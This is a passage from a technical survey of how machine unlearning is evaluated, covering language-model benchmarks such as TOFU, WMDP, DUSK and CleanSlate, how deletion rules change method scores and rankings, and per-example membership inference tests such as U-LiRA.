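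Some of the supporting text can be older than the work. The Weeknd's song "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, and about 20% of the song's words are in seven-word sequences that also appear in a collection from before its release. Deleting every copy of the song would not delete the poem.

Requests also differ in scope. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) distinguishes instance-level requests, which target a single statement such as "Ron is 16 years old", from domain-level requests, which target a whole subject such as the Harry Potter universe. For both, it defines a "real" forget set, which contains the training texts that match the request, and a larger "ideal" one, which adds paraphrases of the same information even if they don't appear in the training data.

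A model retrained without the real forget set may still work out Ron's age from other texts. This is a failure only if the aim is to stop the model from stating his age.

### What the standard benchmarks delete

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models and found that 82% tested their methods with one set of questions about the forgotten material and another about retained material. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, accounted for 31% of the papers. The table compares these two with MUSE and RWKU, which also appear often in this research.

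| Benchmark | What the request names | What the method receives | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | The training questions and answers about them | Yes |
| MUSE | Harry Potter books or news articles | The documents | Yes |
| WMDP | Hazardous topics | Articles on the topic, which may not have been in the training data | No |
| RWKU | Famous people | Only the names, so text about them has to be generated | No |

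**TOFU** contains 200 fictional authors generated with GPT-4, each with 20 question-answer pairs. Researchers fine-tune a language model on all 4,000 pairs and then unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10%). The model learned about these authors only from fine-tuning, so researchers can produce a retrained reference by fine-tuning on the remaining authors alone. Deleting an author is a correlated deletion because it removes 20 related pairs at once. But the same procedure generated every author, and each question concerns only one author, so any 20 authors are likely to resemble the other 180. TOFU is therefore close to random deletion across authors, unless someone picks them for difficulty, as Cheng and colleagues did.

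MUSE deletes whole documents. Its Books version targets one book series, while its News version deletes articles from a collection of similar ones, which is closer to random deletion. MUSE tests separately whether the model can continue the deleted text word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content. It also measures privacy leakage, performance on retained material, and how well methods handle larger forget sets and repeated deletion requests.

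**WMDP** is a benchmark for deleting knowledge by topic. It tests whether a model can still answer multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. Its forget data only approximates the topic, and no one knows exactly which training texts the model learned the answers from. There is also no model retrained without those texts to compare against, so WMDP tests suppression of a subject rather than unlearning in the strict sense.

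OpenUnlearning (2025) is a common framework for running methods and metrics. It makes results easier to compare, but Jha and colleagues point out that such benchmarks mostly start after someone has specified what to forget.

### Forget and retain questions kept apart

When researchers delete random images, the forgotten and retained images look alike. In the language benchmarks, forget and retain questions often differ so clearly that a method can score well just by recognising the subject.

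Thaker and colleagues showed that a simple filter can handle TOFU's questions without any change to the model. The full name of each author in the dataset appears in nearly every question or answer about them, so the filter checks for the forgotten names and returns a refusal if it finds one. It handled every question correctly for the 1% and 5% forget sets, and 99.7% of the forget questions for the 10% set.

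A method called ECO uses a trained classifier to decide whether a question concerns forgotten material. On WMDP, the classifier had learned to rely on the word "college", which appeared in the headings of retain questions but not forget questions. Without the headings, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

Thaker and colleagues then asked TOFU models about two authors at once, one forgotten and one retained. A retrained model invented an answer about the first and answered correctly about the second. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both questions, and ECO often did the same. Gradient ascent already gave worse answers about the retained author when that question was asked alone, and pairing the questions made little difference.

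They also replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget data. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam that WMDP uses to test retained knowledge. The change should not matter to a model that knows the right answer, but accuracy fell by 12% for the original model and by 27% after unlearning with RMU.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended these tests into a benchmark called BLUR, which adds combined questions to TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and an older Harry Potter benchmark. To measure how much of a retained answer survives, they compare the unlearned model's answer with the original model's. They find the longest sequence of words that the two answers share in order, and divide its length by the length of the original model's answer. A score of 1 means the whole answer survives.

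| Method | Harry Potter, retain question alone | Harry Potter, combined | RWKU, retain question alone | RWKU, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| SCRUB | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The combined questions cut the scores by half or more. Part of this drop may come from the format, since any model may give shorter answers when asked two questions at once. Correct answers that are worded differently also score lower.

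The effect of inserted words depends on the unlearning method. When Hu and colleagues used a longer list of terms from the forget data as wrong options in MMLU, RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%. Gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB stayed within one percentage point of their earlier accuracy, perhaps because they had made the inserted terms less probable as answers.

Fine-tuning can also undo some of the forgetting, especially when the new text overlaps in topic with the forgotten material. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on texts that did not contain the answers to the test questions. After gradient ascent on the Harry Potter material, the score on forgotten questions was 0.29. Fine-tuning on paragraphs about Harry himself raised it to 0.49, and general text about wizards and magic raised it to 0.35. Meaningless placeholder text did not change it. A benchmark that fine-tunes only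 on unrelated text could therefore make the forgetting look more durable than it is.

### Facts that both sets contain

BLUR combines two questions, but each question still belongs to either the forget set or the retain set. In real collections, the same fact often appears in both sets. If a newspaper withdraws a report on an earthquake in Tokyo, Wikipedia may still describe the earthquake, and a model retrained without the report would still be able to answer questions about it.

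*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this situation. It uses five documents about 120 invented professors, each written in a different style, such as an interview or a news story. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents. The other 60 are split evenly, so each document has 12 professors who appear nowhere else. The forget set is one document, which describes 72 professors, but a model retrained without it should lack the facts about only 12 of them. The retrained model should also lack the document's wording for all 72, which matters if the deletion request is about copyright.

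The table shows how closely the models' answers match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original model.

| Model | Facts only in the deleted document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in retained documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
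| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |

Retraining lowers the score by 79 points for facts found only in the deleted document and by 0.3 points for shared facts. None of the nine methods that Jeung and colleagues tested came close to this pattern. All of them left the model with too much knowledge about the 12 professors and lowered its score on the shared facts by at least 24 points. Most methods stopped the model from reproducing the document's wording, so a test of copied text alone would have made them look much more successful.

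The stopping rule explains some of the damage. Jeung and colleagues ran each method until its score on facts found only in retained documents fell below 70, which guaranteed some loss. But for eight of the nine methods, scores on shared facts fell proportionally more than scores on these retained-only facts, even though four remaining documents still supported the shared facts. For the ninth, RMU, the two losses were about equal. TOFU cannot reveal this problem because no retained author's data repeats the facts about a forgotten author.

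### A small part of the forget set can be enough

Texts within a forget set can also overlap with each other. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs unlearning methods on random subsets of the WMDP and MUSE forget sets. A coreset is a small subset that can replace a whole dataset. These are the results for WMDP's four-option biology questions, where random guessing would get 75% wrong.

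| Share of forget set used | RMU, hazardous questions wrong (%) | RMU, MMLU accuracy (%) | NPO, hazardous questions wrong (%) | NPO, MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.4 | 58.5 | 35.4 | 58.5 |
| 5% | 72.0 | 56.7 | 72.5 | 54.1 |
| 10% | 72.4 | 56.7 | 74.5 | 50.7 |
| 100% | 69.5 | 57.5 | 74.1 | 52.2 |

A random 5% of the forget set worked about as well as the whole set for both methods. Choosing the texts more carefully, for example by how strongly the model had memorised them, made little difference. Pal and colleagues found a similar effect on MUSE.

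On WMDP, the small subsets needed more passes through the data. RMU normally makes one pass through the forget set, but with 1% of the data it took more than 70 passes to reach a comparable result. A pass through 5% of the texts involves a twentieth as many updates as a full pass, but the extra passes offset this, so the smaller set reduces the data needed but not the computation.

Pal and colleagues then used another language model to reduce the subsets further, to the words most relevant to the topic. Training on these keywords alone produced most of the effect. This fits the "SARS-CoV-2" experiment, in which a single term from the forget data made the RMU-trained model fail on questions about other subjects. RMU may train the model to break down whenever the topic's vocabulary appears, and a small sample of articles contains most of that vocabulary.

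Random deletion is nearly harmless because the deleted examples resemble retained ones. In forget sets for language models, the deleted examples mainly resemble each other. The model may need to change a great deal to forget them, but a few of them are enough for an unlearning method to identify what to suppress. For example, if 60 articles in a forget set discuss the same virus, a random 5% of the set will include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

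Pal and colleagues suspect that the effect would shrink if the texts were independent of one another. They did not test TOFU, but an experiment in *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that small subsets would work badly on it. The model had memorised ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors, and the researchers used gradient ascent to remove five facts per author. The probability of the correct answer fell from nearly 1 to 0.31 for those five facts. It fell to 0.62 for the other five, about the same as for authors the model was supposed to remember (0.66), so forgetting half the facts about a person did no specific damage to the other half.

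The amount of text in a forget set is a poor measure of how much a model has to forget. Thousands of articles on virology may together convey roughly one instruction, while a TOFU forget set of 20 authors contains 400 separate question-answer pairs.

Unlearning from a small subset may also be less durable. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on up to 600 examples from unrelated tasks, some models that had unlearned from a subset recovered the hazardous knowledge faster than those that had used the full set. The two kinds of model resisted adversarial prompts about equally well.

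### CleanSlate: from a request to a forget set

Most of these benchmarks supply the forget set. Jha and colleagues built CleanSlate to test the step before that, which they call curation. It covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books. The goal is to stop a model from reciting certain works while it keeps its knowledge about them. A run has four steps:

1. A request names 50 works that the model can partly recite. (One model could recite only 38.)
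2. A curator, meaning a procedure that turns the request into a forget set, selects passages.
3. A fixed unlearning method trains the model on those passages.
4. Researchers test how much the model can still recite, from both the requested works and all the others.

To measure recitation, they slide a window along each work. The first 100 characters in the window are the prompt $x$, and the next 100 are the continuation $z$. The probability that the model produces exactly this continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates one at a time:

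$$p_z=\prod_t p_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t}).$$

A passage counts as extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.001, meaning the model would produce it at least once in 1,000 attempts on average.

Two of the four curators use BM25, a standard keyword search, on different training collections. A third, Infini-gram, searches for the longest exact matches. The fourth, called "evaluation-aware", takes its passages directly from the requested works, including all the passages in the test. Jha and colleagues use it to check the benchmark and do not propose it as a practical curator. The table gives averages over six models, with SimNPO as the unlearning method.

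| Curator | Fewer extractable passages, requested works (%) | Fewer extractable passages, other works (%) | Change in knowledge about the works (points) | Change in general abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining data | 21.4 | 23.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Keyword search, later training data | 20.5 | 26.1 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact matches, later training data | 21.6 | 26.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
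| Evaluation-aware | 99.4 | 86.3 | −6.5 | −5.5 |

On average, keyword search and exact matching reduced recitation of the requested works no more than recitation of the other works, but the results varied widely between models. With keyword search in the pretraining data, OLMo-3-32B lost 43% of its extractable passages from the requested works and 31% from the others, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 29% and 51%, respectively. Two of the smaller models hardly changed.

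Selecting the tested passages directly almost eliminated recitation of the requested works, but it also did a lot of other damage. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points on a reasoning test, and Qwen3-8B lost 22 points on questions about the content of the songs and books, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

The curators also differ in how much text they supply. For Llama-3.1-8B, keyword search in the pretraining data produced 2,901 passages, while the evaluation-aware curator produced 8,513. For OLMo-3-32B, the numbers were 2,737 and 67,323. SimNPO made one pass through each set, so it made many more updates with the evaluation-aware sets. Some of the difference in results may come from the amount of training rather than the choice of passages.

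The weak suppression after keyword search also depends on the unlearning method. Jha and colleagues gave identical forget sets from the pretraining search to three methods and averaged the results over three models:

| Method | Fewer extractable passages, requested works (%) | Fewer extractable passages, other works (%) | Change in general abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
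| UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |

Keyword search therefore found enough text for UNDIAL to suppress nearly everything in the request. UNDIAL made two passes through the data and SimNPO only one, which may explain part of the gap between them. But UNDIAL also suppressed most of the other works, so keyword search with UNDIAL was no more selective than the evaluation-aware curator.

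How serious that is depends on the developer's aims. A company that has to stop its model from reciting 50 songs may not mind if the model stops reciting others too, but it would mind if the model lost reasoning ability. The setup may also have made selectivity harder, because the retain data was Wikipedia text and the training included nothing to preserve other lyrics. CleanSlate lets a curator supply retain data too, so an obvious next test would be to add songs from outside the request.

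Completely suppressing a song may also remove more than retraining without it would. CleanSlate has no retrained reference model, but Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-32B both give high probabilities to repetitive parts of the chorus of The Weeknd's "Drive", which came out after their training data was collected. A model retrained without a song might likewise still complete some of its passages, and CleanSlate would count those completions as failures.

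### Asking the model what it knows

Searching for supporting text requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have, so some researchers generate the forget set instead. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write textbook-style material about the topic to be removed. Xu and colleagues object that a different model's text may not match what the target model has learned, so their method, BiForget, has the target model generate the forget set itself.

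For a domain such as Harry Potter, BiForget prompts the model to list characters and concepts, then to write questions, answers and other text about each. It then uses adversarial prompts to draw out material that ordinary questions miss, and selects answers to which the model gives unusually high probability, a sign of memorisation. For a single statement, it prompts the model for paraphrases. It stops when new texts add little variety.

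Xu and colleagues report that their Harry Potter set was half the size of earlier ones but more relevant and varied, and that it led to more robust forgetting with less damage. Their relevance score is weak evidence, though, because it measures distances on a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the texts, and t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably.

Asking a model to forget facts it has never seen can harm its knowledge of authors it should retain. In a second experiment with the 20 TOFU authors, Kim and colleagues added five such facts per author to the five known facts in the request. The added facts hardly helped the model forget the known ones, for which the probability of the correct answer fell to 0.29, compared with 0.31 without the additions. But for retained authors, it fell to 0.41, compared with 0.66.

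The gradients explain the damage. If $g_k$, $g_u$ and $g_r$ are the average gradients for the known, unknown and retained facts, one small step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes the loss on the retained facts by about

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,g_k^{T}g_r+\frac{\eta}{2}\,g_u^{T}g_r.$$

Kim and colleagues found that the second term was much larger than the first. A model already gives a low probability to an answer that was not in its training data, so the gradient for that answer is large. Because there is no specific memory to erase, the update mostly disturbs abilities that the model also uses for other questions.

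Their remedy, CONFS, tries to limit the request to facts the model has learned. It prompts the model several times for all the information it can generate about a person, then uses GPT-4o to split the answers into single facts. It follows up on some of these with further prompts, such as one for the publication year of a book in an answer. It turns each fact into a question, runs the question through the model five times, and drops facts that the model's answers tend to contradict.

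Kim and colleagues compared the resulting forget sets for TOFU with the facts the model had been trained on. The loss on retained authors was 0.45 before unlearning.

| Forget set | Facts outside the true forget set (%) | Increase in loss on retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled freely by a language model | 91 | 3.53 |
| Text generated by RWKU's procedure | 68 | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 54 | 0.11 |

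CONFS did the least damage, but more than half of its facts were outside the true forget set. It also led to weaker forgetting than the true set in some tests. Under NPO, the probability of correct answers about forgotten authors fell to 0.44 with CONFS and to 0.32 with the true set. For retained authors, it was 0.68 with CONFS and 0.35 with the true set, so some of CONFS's apparent benefit probably comes from changing the model less overall.

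CONFS counts a fact as memorised if the model outputs it consistently, whether or not it is true and whichever document it came from. This definition suits a person who wants a chatbot to stop repeating a false claim about them. It is less suitable for an author who wants a particular book's influence removed, because the model may have learned the same facts from reviews. It also misses information stored in the model that does not appear in its answers.

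## How the deletion rule changes scores and rankings

A method's score depends partly on how much the deletion makes the retrained reference differ from the original model. If the difference is small, even a small error is large relative to the change that unlearning had to make.

### The same error on two scales

Wu and Lim measure the distance between two models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the models give an input the probabilities $p_j$ and $q_j$ for each option $j$, and $m_j$ is the average of the two, the distance is

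$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_j p_j\log_2\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\frac12\sum_j q_j\log_2\frac{q_j}{m_j}.$$

The distance between two models' predictions is 0 when the models agree completely and 1 when they put all their probability on different options. A model that splits its probability 90 to 10 between two options is about 0.047 away from one that splits it 70 to 30. Wu and Lim average this distance over many inputs to get both the displacement $D_0$ and the distance that remains after unlearning. A method's progress is one minus the ratio of the remaining distance to $D_0$.

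Wu and Lim measured a median displacement of 0.035 for random deletion and 0.477 for class deletion. Suppose an unlearned model ends up 0.02 from the reference in both cases. Its progress is $1-0.02/0.035\approx0.43$ for random deletion and $1-0.02/0.477\approx0.96$ for class deletion. The remaining error is the same, but the score for random deletion is much lower because there was less distance to cover.

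Scores based on raw accuracy gaps have the opposite problem under random deletion, because they rate the original model highly even though it has unlearned nothing. In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, the retrained reference correctly classified 94.75% of the randomly deleted images. An original model that fits all its training images would differ from the reference by only 5.25 points on the deleted images, by nothing on the retained images, and probably by little on new images. Its tug-of-war score, which multiplies one minus each gap, would be about 0.95 out of 1. When a whole class is deleted, the reference's accuracy on the deleted images is zero, so the same original model would differ by 100 points on those images and score 0.

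Progress avoids this problem because the do-nothing baseline scores 0 under every deletion rule. But dividing by a small displacement also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose both distances in the example could be wrong by up to 0.01 in either direction. The true progress could then be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.78 with a displacement of 0.035, but only from 0.94 to 0.98 with a displacement of 0.477.

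The noise floor also limits the score a perfect method can get. If two models retrained with different seeds are 0.015 apart, a second retrained model would score about 0.57 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. The method that scored 0.43 was therefore only about 0.14 below the practical maximum.

### Three deletion rules on twenty models

Wu and Lim compared three deletion rules on 20 language models, each fine-tuned to sort bank customers' messages into 77 types. They call the rules example, association and class deletion. Example deletion removed 5% of the training messages at random. Association deletion, a form of correlated deletion, removed clusters of similar messages within certain types and kept the other messages of those types. Class deletion removed every training message of four types.

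They measured displacement on the deleted messages and on related messages that neither model had seen. The table gives the medians over the 20 models and the number of messages deleted for one of them, Qwen3.5-0.8B.

| Deletion rule | Displacement, deleted messages | Displacement, related new messages | Messages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (example) | 0.035 | 0.021 | 386 |
| Correlated (association) | 0.150 | 0.149 | 427 |
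| Class | 0.477 | 0.396 | 428 |

Displacement rose in this order in every model. The number of deleted messages cannot explain the difference, because class deletion removed only 11% more messages than random deletion but had almost 14 times the median displacement.

In Wu and Lim's results for Qwen3.5-0.8B, another correlated forget set, with 386 messages, had a displacement of 0.087, compared with 0.030 for the random set of the same size. A third correlated set, with 407 messages, had a displacement of 0.225. Correlated deletions of similar size can therefore differ from each other almost as much as they differ from random deletion.

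Wu and Lim's choice of targets may have widened the gap between the rules. They deleted only classes that the original model classified with at least 70% accuracy and clusters that it classified with at least 65%. A random forget set also includes messages from types that the model often gets wrong, where accuracy has less room to fall. The effect was probably small, since the original model classified about 94% of retained messages correctly.

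Qwen3.5-0.8B is also the only model for which Wu and Lim report the noise floor. Its displacement under random deletion was at most about twice that noise, so they did not pursue random deletion further in their comparison of methods. For the other 19 models, nobody knows how much of the displacement under random deletion is noise.

### When the ranking changes

Before their main comparison, Wu and Lim ran five methods on Qwen3.5-0.8B with default settings. Uniformization is a control that pushes the model towards giving all options the same probability. The table shows progress on the deleted messages.

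| Method | Random | Correlated | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | −0.53 | −0.75 | 0.30 |
| GradDiff | −0.53 | −0.68 | 0.22 |
| Gradient ascent | −0.99 | −0.87 | 0.28 |
| Uniformization | −10.34 | −2.26 | −0.22 |

RMU hardly changed the model in these runs. It still ranked first under random and correlated deletion, because every other method moved the model away from the reference. Under class deletion, NPO ranked first and RMU ranked fourth.

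The progress ratio can be misleading. Uniformization moved the model 0.31 further from the reference under random deletion and 0.44 further under correlated deletion, so it did more damage in the correlated case. Its progress score was still far better there, but only because the displacement was larger.

Wu and Lim warn that these trial runs should not replace their main comparison. Most of the methods also damaged accuracy or calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) on retained messages beyond the benchmark's limits. With gentler settings, the methods would probably have scored closer to zero under random deletion, so these results mostly show that the default settings were too strong for such a small task.

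Their later runs are better evidence because they chose the settings on separate development data. These runs cover correlated and class deletion, with three seeds and three forget sets for each rule. Under class deletion, SimNPO made more progress than GradDiff in all nine combinations, and its scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.70. Under correlated deletion, it beat GradDiff in only four of the nine, and its scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.24. On the correlated set with the smallest displacement, even Uniformization beat SimNPO with all three seeds.

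SimNPO would have been the clear winner on a benchmark with only class deletions, but no method would have won reliably if the benchmark had used only these correlated deletions. The deletion rule may not be the only cause of this difference, because Wu and Lim selected the settings for the two rules in different ways. The displacements under correlated deletion are also small, so noise can reorder the methods more easily.

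### A ranking that stays the same

The February 2026 paper *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* reports the same ranking of seven methods under random, class-specific and adversarial deletion. The comparison uses four datasets, with 10% of each deleted. The adversarial rule deletes the examples whose gradients align most closely with the average gradient of the training data.

The paper's own method, SRAGU, builds on AGU, an earlier method that makes the largest changes to the parameters that respond most strongly to the forget set. SRAGU also reduces the changes in layers that appear unstable. Boundary Unlearning, another existing method, shifts the decision boundary.

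The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The distance is the largest sum of absolute differences in probability from the retrained reference on any forgotten image, and it can range from 0 to 2. The last column comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, which also used a 10% adversarial deletion.

| Method | Random | Class | Adversarial | Adversarial, separate experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
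| SRAGU | 0.145 | 0.182 | 0.224 | 0.032 |
| AGU | 0.198 | 0.267 | 0.356 | 0.169 |
| SalUn | 0.301 | 0.398 | 0.521 | 0.142 |
| Boundary Unlearning | 0.321 | 0.432 | 0.567 | 0.153 |
| SCRUB | 0.342 | 0.456 | 0.598 | 0.120 |
| Amnesiac | 0.365 | 0.489 | 0.645 | 0.105 |
| SISA | 0.389 | 0.521 | 0.687 | 0.079 |

In the main experiment, the methods rank in the same order under all three deletion rules. This holds for all four datasets and for a second distance that averages over the forgotten examples. The rule changes only the gaps between methods: on CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and worst grows from 0.244 under random deletion to 0.463 under adversarial deletion.

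The separate experiment undermines this result. It uses the same dataset, the same kind of network and the same share of deleted data as the main experiment. SRAGU still ranks first, but the order of the other methods is almost completely reversed. SISA rises from last place to second, and AGU falls from second place to last. The retrained reference's accuracy is 74% in the main experiment and 91% in the separate one. In the main experiment, the reference's distance from itself on CIFAR-10 is between 0.11 and 0.15, although the paper defines that distance as zero.

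The main distances are also surprisingly small. Two separately trained CIFAR-10 networks usually give some images different labels with high confidence, so the largest distance over 5,000 images should be close to 2. Because of these inconsistencies, the paper is weak evidence that rankings hold when the deletion rule changes.

SISA unlearns exactly, so its distance from a single retrained network reflects the difference between an ensemble and a single network. Its last place would therefore not show poor forgetting, even if the figures were right. A fair reference would be another SISA ensemble trained without the forget set.

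The comparison also has no do-nothing baseline, so the displacement under each rule is unknown. The distances grow from random to class to adversarial deletion, but this could happen even if the methods made more progress. For example, if the displacement were 0.5 under random deletion and 1.5 under adversarial deletion, SRAGU's distances of 0.145 and 0.224 would correspond to progress of 0.71 and 0.85.

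### What an unmoved boundary can hide

Deleted records can leave a trace even when the average displacement is low. Qwen3.5-0.8B's displacement of 0.030 under random deletion is an average over 386 messages, so it could come from a tiny change on every message or from complete disagreement between the two models on about 12 of them. Wu and Lim do not treat their result as evidence that the model had memorised nothing, or that keeping the original model would satisfy a privacy requirement.

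A model's confidence in the correct label can fall from 99% to 90% without changing the predicted label or the accuracy score, but someone who knows what confidence to expect could use that difference to identify a forgotten record.

Most membership inference attacks in unlearning research apply one rule to every example. For instance, an attack might classify any photo that the model labels with over 95% confidence as part of the training set. Such a rule doesn't account for how easy or hard each photo is to label without training on it.

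In a hypothetical example, an unlearned model gives the correct label 90% confidence on each of two photos. Models that never trained on these photos usually give the correct label 99% on the first, a typical photo of a child, and only 30% on the second, which is blurred. The 95% rule treats both photos as unseen. An attacker who knows what confidence to expect for each photo would suspect both, because 90% is too low for the typical photo and too high for the blurred one.

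### A separate test for each record

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built an attack called U-LiRA that makes this comparison for each example. It adapts an existing privacy attack, the likelihood ratio attack, in these steps:

1. Train many models on random samples of the data, so that some have trained on the example and others have not.
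2. Run the unlearning method on the models that trained on the example.
3. Record the probability $p$ that each model gives to the correct label, and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
4. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the unlearned models and another to the values from the models that never saw the example.
5. Check which distribution better explains the value from the model under attack.

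If that value is $o$, the attack's estimate of the probability that the model trained on the example and then unlearned it is

$$\frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+\mathcal N(o;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)}.$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the density of a normal distribution, $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation for the unlearned models, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are those for the models that never saw the example. If unlearning were perfect, the two distributions would be the same and the estimate would always be 0.5.

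For the typical photo, a confidence of 99% converts to 4.6 and one of 90% to 2.2. If these are the two means and both standard deviations are 0.8, a model with 90% confidence gets an estimate of about 0.99 from the attack. By that estimate, the model had almost certainly trained on the photo, even though all the models label it correctly.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and unlearned 40 forget sets from each network. Each forget set was a partial class deletion of 200 images chosen at random from one class. They compared the forgotten images with unseen images from the same class.

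Without any unlearning, both U-LiRA and an ordinary attack had an accuracy above 78%. After unlearning with SCRUB or L1-sparse, the strongest methods in the test, the ordinary attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the ordinary attack's. If the ordinary attack had an accuracy of 54%, U-LiRA's would be between 58% and 62%.

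The methods rank in a similar order under both attacks. An attack that needs little compute may therefore be good enough to compare methods, even though it makes all of them look safer than they are.

The averages also hid large differences between images. Every method made some forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning. Some retained images became more exposed too, and after NegGrad+ this was true of nearly 70% of the retained images. Hayes and colleagues think this happens because many methods train further on the retain set and fit it even more closely.

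### Forgetting too much can expose a record

Hayes and colleagues also tested PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses and 300 special examples: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts and 100 false or hostile answers. They then unlearned one of these three groups at a time.

When the model was fine-tuned to unlearn the random strings, U-LiRA did worst after two passes through the data. By the tenth pass, it was as successful as before unlearning, because the model now gave the strings a lower probability than a model that had never seen them would, which made them easy to recognise. A benchmark that rewarded low probability would have favoured the tenth pass over the second. For the private facts and false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%.

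They then modified the method to try to stop at the right moment for each string, leaving a string out of further updates once the model assigned it a lower probability than models never trained on it did. Many strings kept becoming less likely anyway, because the updates for other strings affected them too. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

Testing a single unlearned model can also make a record look safe by chance. Hayes and colleagues trained and unlearned 100 models that differed only in the order of the training data. U-LiRA usually identified one forgotten image with high confidence, but it wrongly classed the image as unseen for ten of the models.

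Random selection is useful for these tests because the forgotten and unseen examples come from the same population. If researchers instead delete one hospital's scans, an attacker who compares them with other hospitals' scans might succeed just by recognising the camera. Testing on unseen scans from the same hospital avoids this, but there may not be any. Random selection also lets researchers reuse models, since the same set includes models trained with and without each image.

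### The NeurIPS 2023 competition

The NeurIPS competition on unlearning, which ran on Kaggle from September to November 2023, also tested each forgotten example separately. It attracted 1,923 submissions from 72 countries. In its scenario, an age predictor has been trained on people's photos, and some of those people ask for their data to be deleted.

Each request deletes correlated examples, but if the people who leave are a representative sample of all users, the forget set as a whole is close to random. Retraining would then change the decision boundary very little, and an accuracy-based score would be too high for the baseline that leaves the model unchanged.

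The competition's forgetting score instead depended on how well an attacker could tell unlearned models from retrained ones. For each forgotten photo, Triantafillou and colleagues looked for the confidence cut-off that best separated the two groups. They also tried attacks with two cut-offs, which pick out values inside a narrow band, because a single cut-off is not always enough. For example, if retrained models give a photo anywhere from 60% to 99% confidence and unlearned models always give it about 90%, the two groups may have similar averages, but a value very close to 90% suggests unlearning.

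Triantafillou and colleagues estimated $\varepsilon$ for each photo because two methods with similar overall estimates can differ greatly on individual photos. They found that the leading methods kept their ranking under several variations of the scoring procedure, including some that need less compute, and that the best entries beat existing methods.

These results do not show whether the methods would rank the same under another deletion rule. The competition defines unlearning for a fixed dataset and forget set, and Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is weaker than the usual one. A good score is evidence about that forget set, not about every deletion request the developer might receive.

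### Worst cases, repeated requests and comparing models

In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues argue that privacy tests should report the worst cases, because people care about what could happen to their own data. They keep the full distribution of the competition's $\varepsilon$ estimates instead of averaging them.

An attack's average accuracy can be close to chance even when some people have lost their privacy. Suppose an attack examines 1,000 forgotten records and 1,000 unseen ones. It identifies 20 of the forgotten records with certainty and guesses the rest by coin toss. Its average accuracy is 50.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing alone, even though it has compromised the privacy of 20 people.

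Such tests can require an extremely large amount of computation. Grimes and colleagues calculate that an earlier version of the likelihood ratio attack for unlearning needed more than 2.5 million unlearning runs for each method. They propose a version that needs only one run. It is weaker than the full attack but much stronger than the simple attacks usually used.

Random deletion can test whether a method damages the model when deletion requests keep arriving. One experiment deleted a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images at a time, for about 40 rounds, and included a baseline with no unlearning. BadTeach, which uses an incompetent teacher to induce forgetting, quickly reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Other methods maintained or improved accuracy.

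Random deletion works well for testing repeated unlearning because the retrained reference changes little in each round. If accuracy collapses after a few rounds, the method is almost certainly the cause. After a class deletion, by contrast, unlearning is supposed to produce some of the change. However, the settings may have contributed to BadTeach's failure, because Grimes and colleagues chose them for accuracy and resistance to a simple membership attack, not specifically for repeated use.

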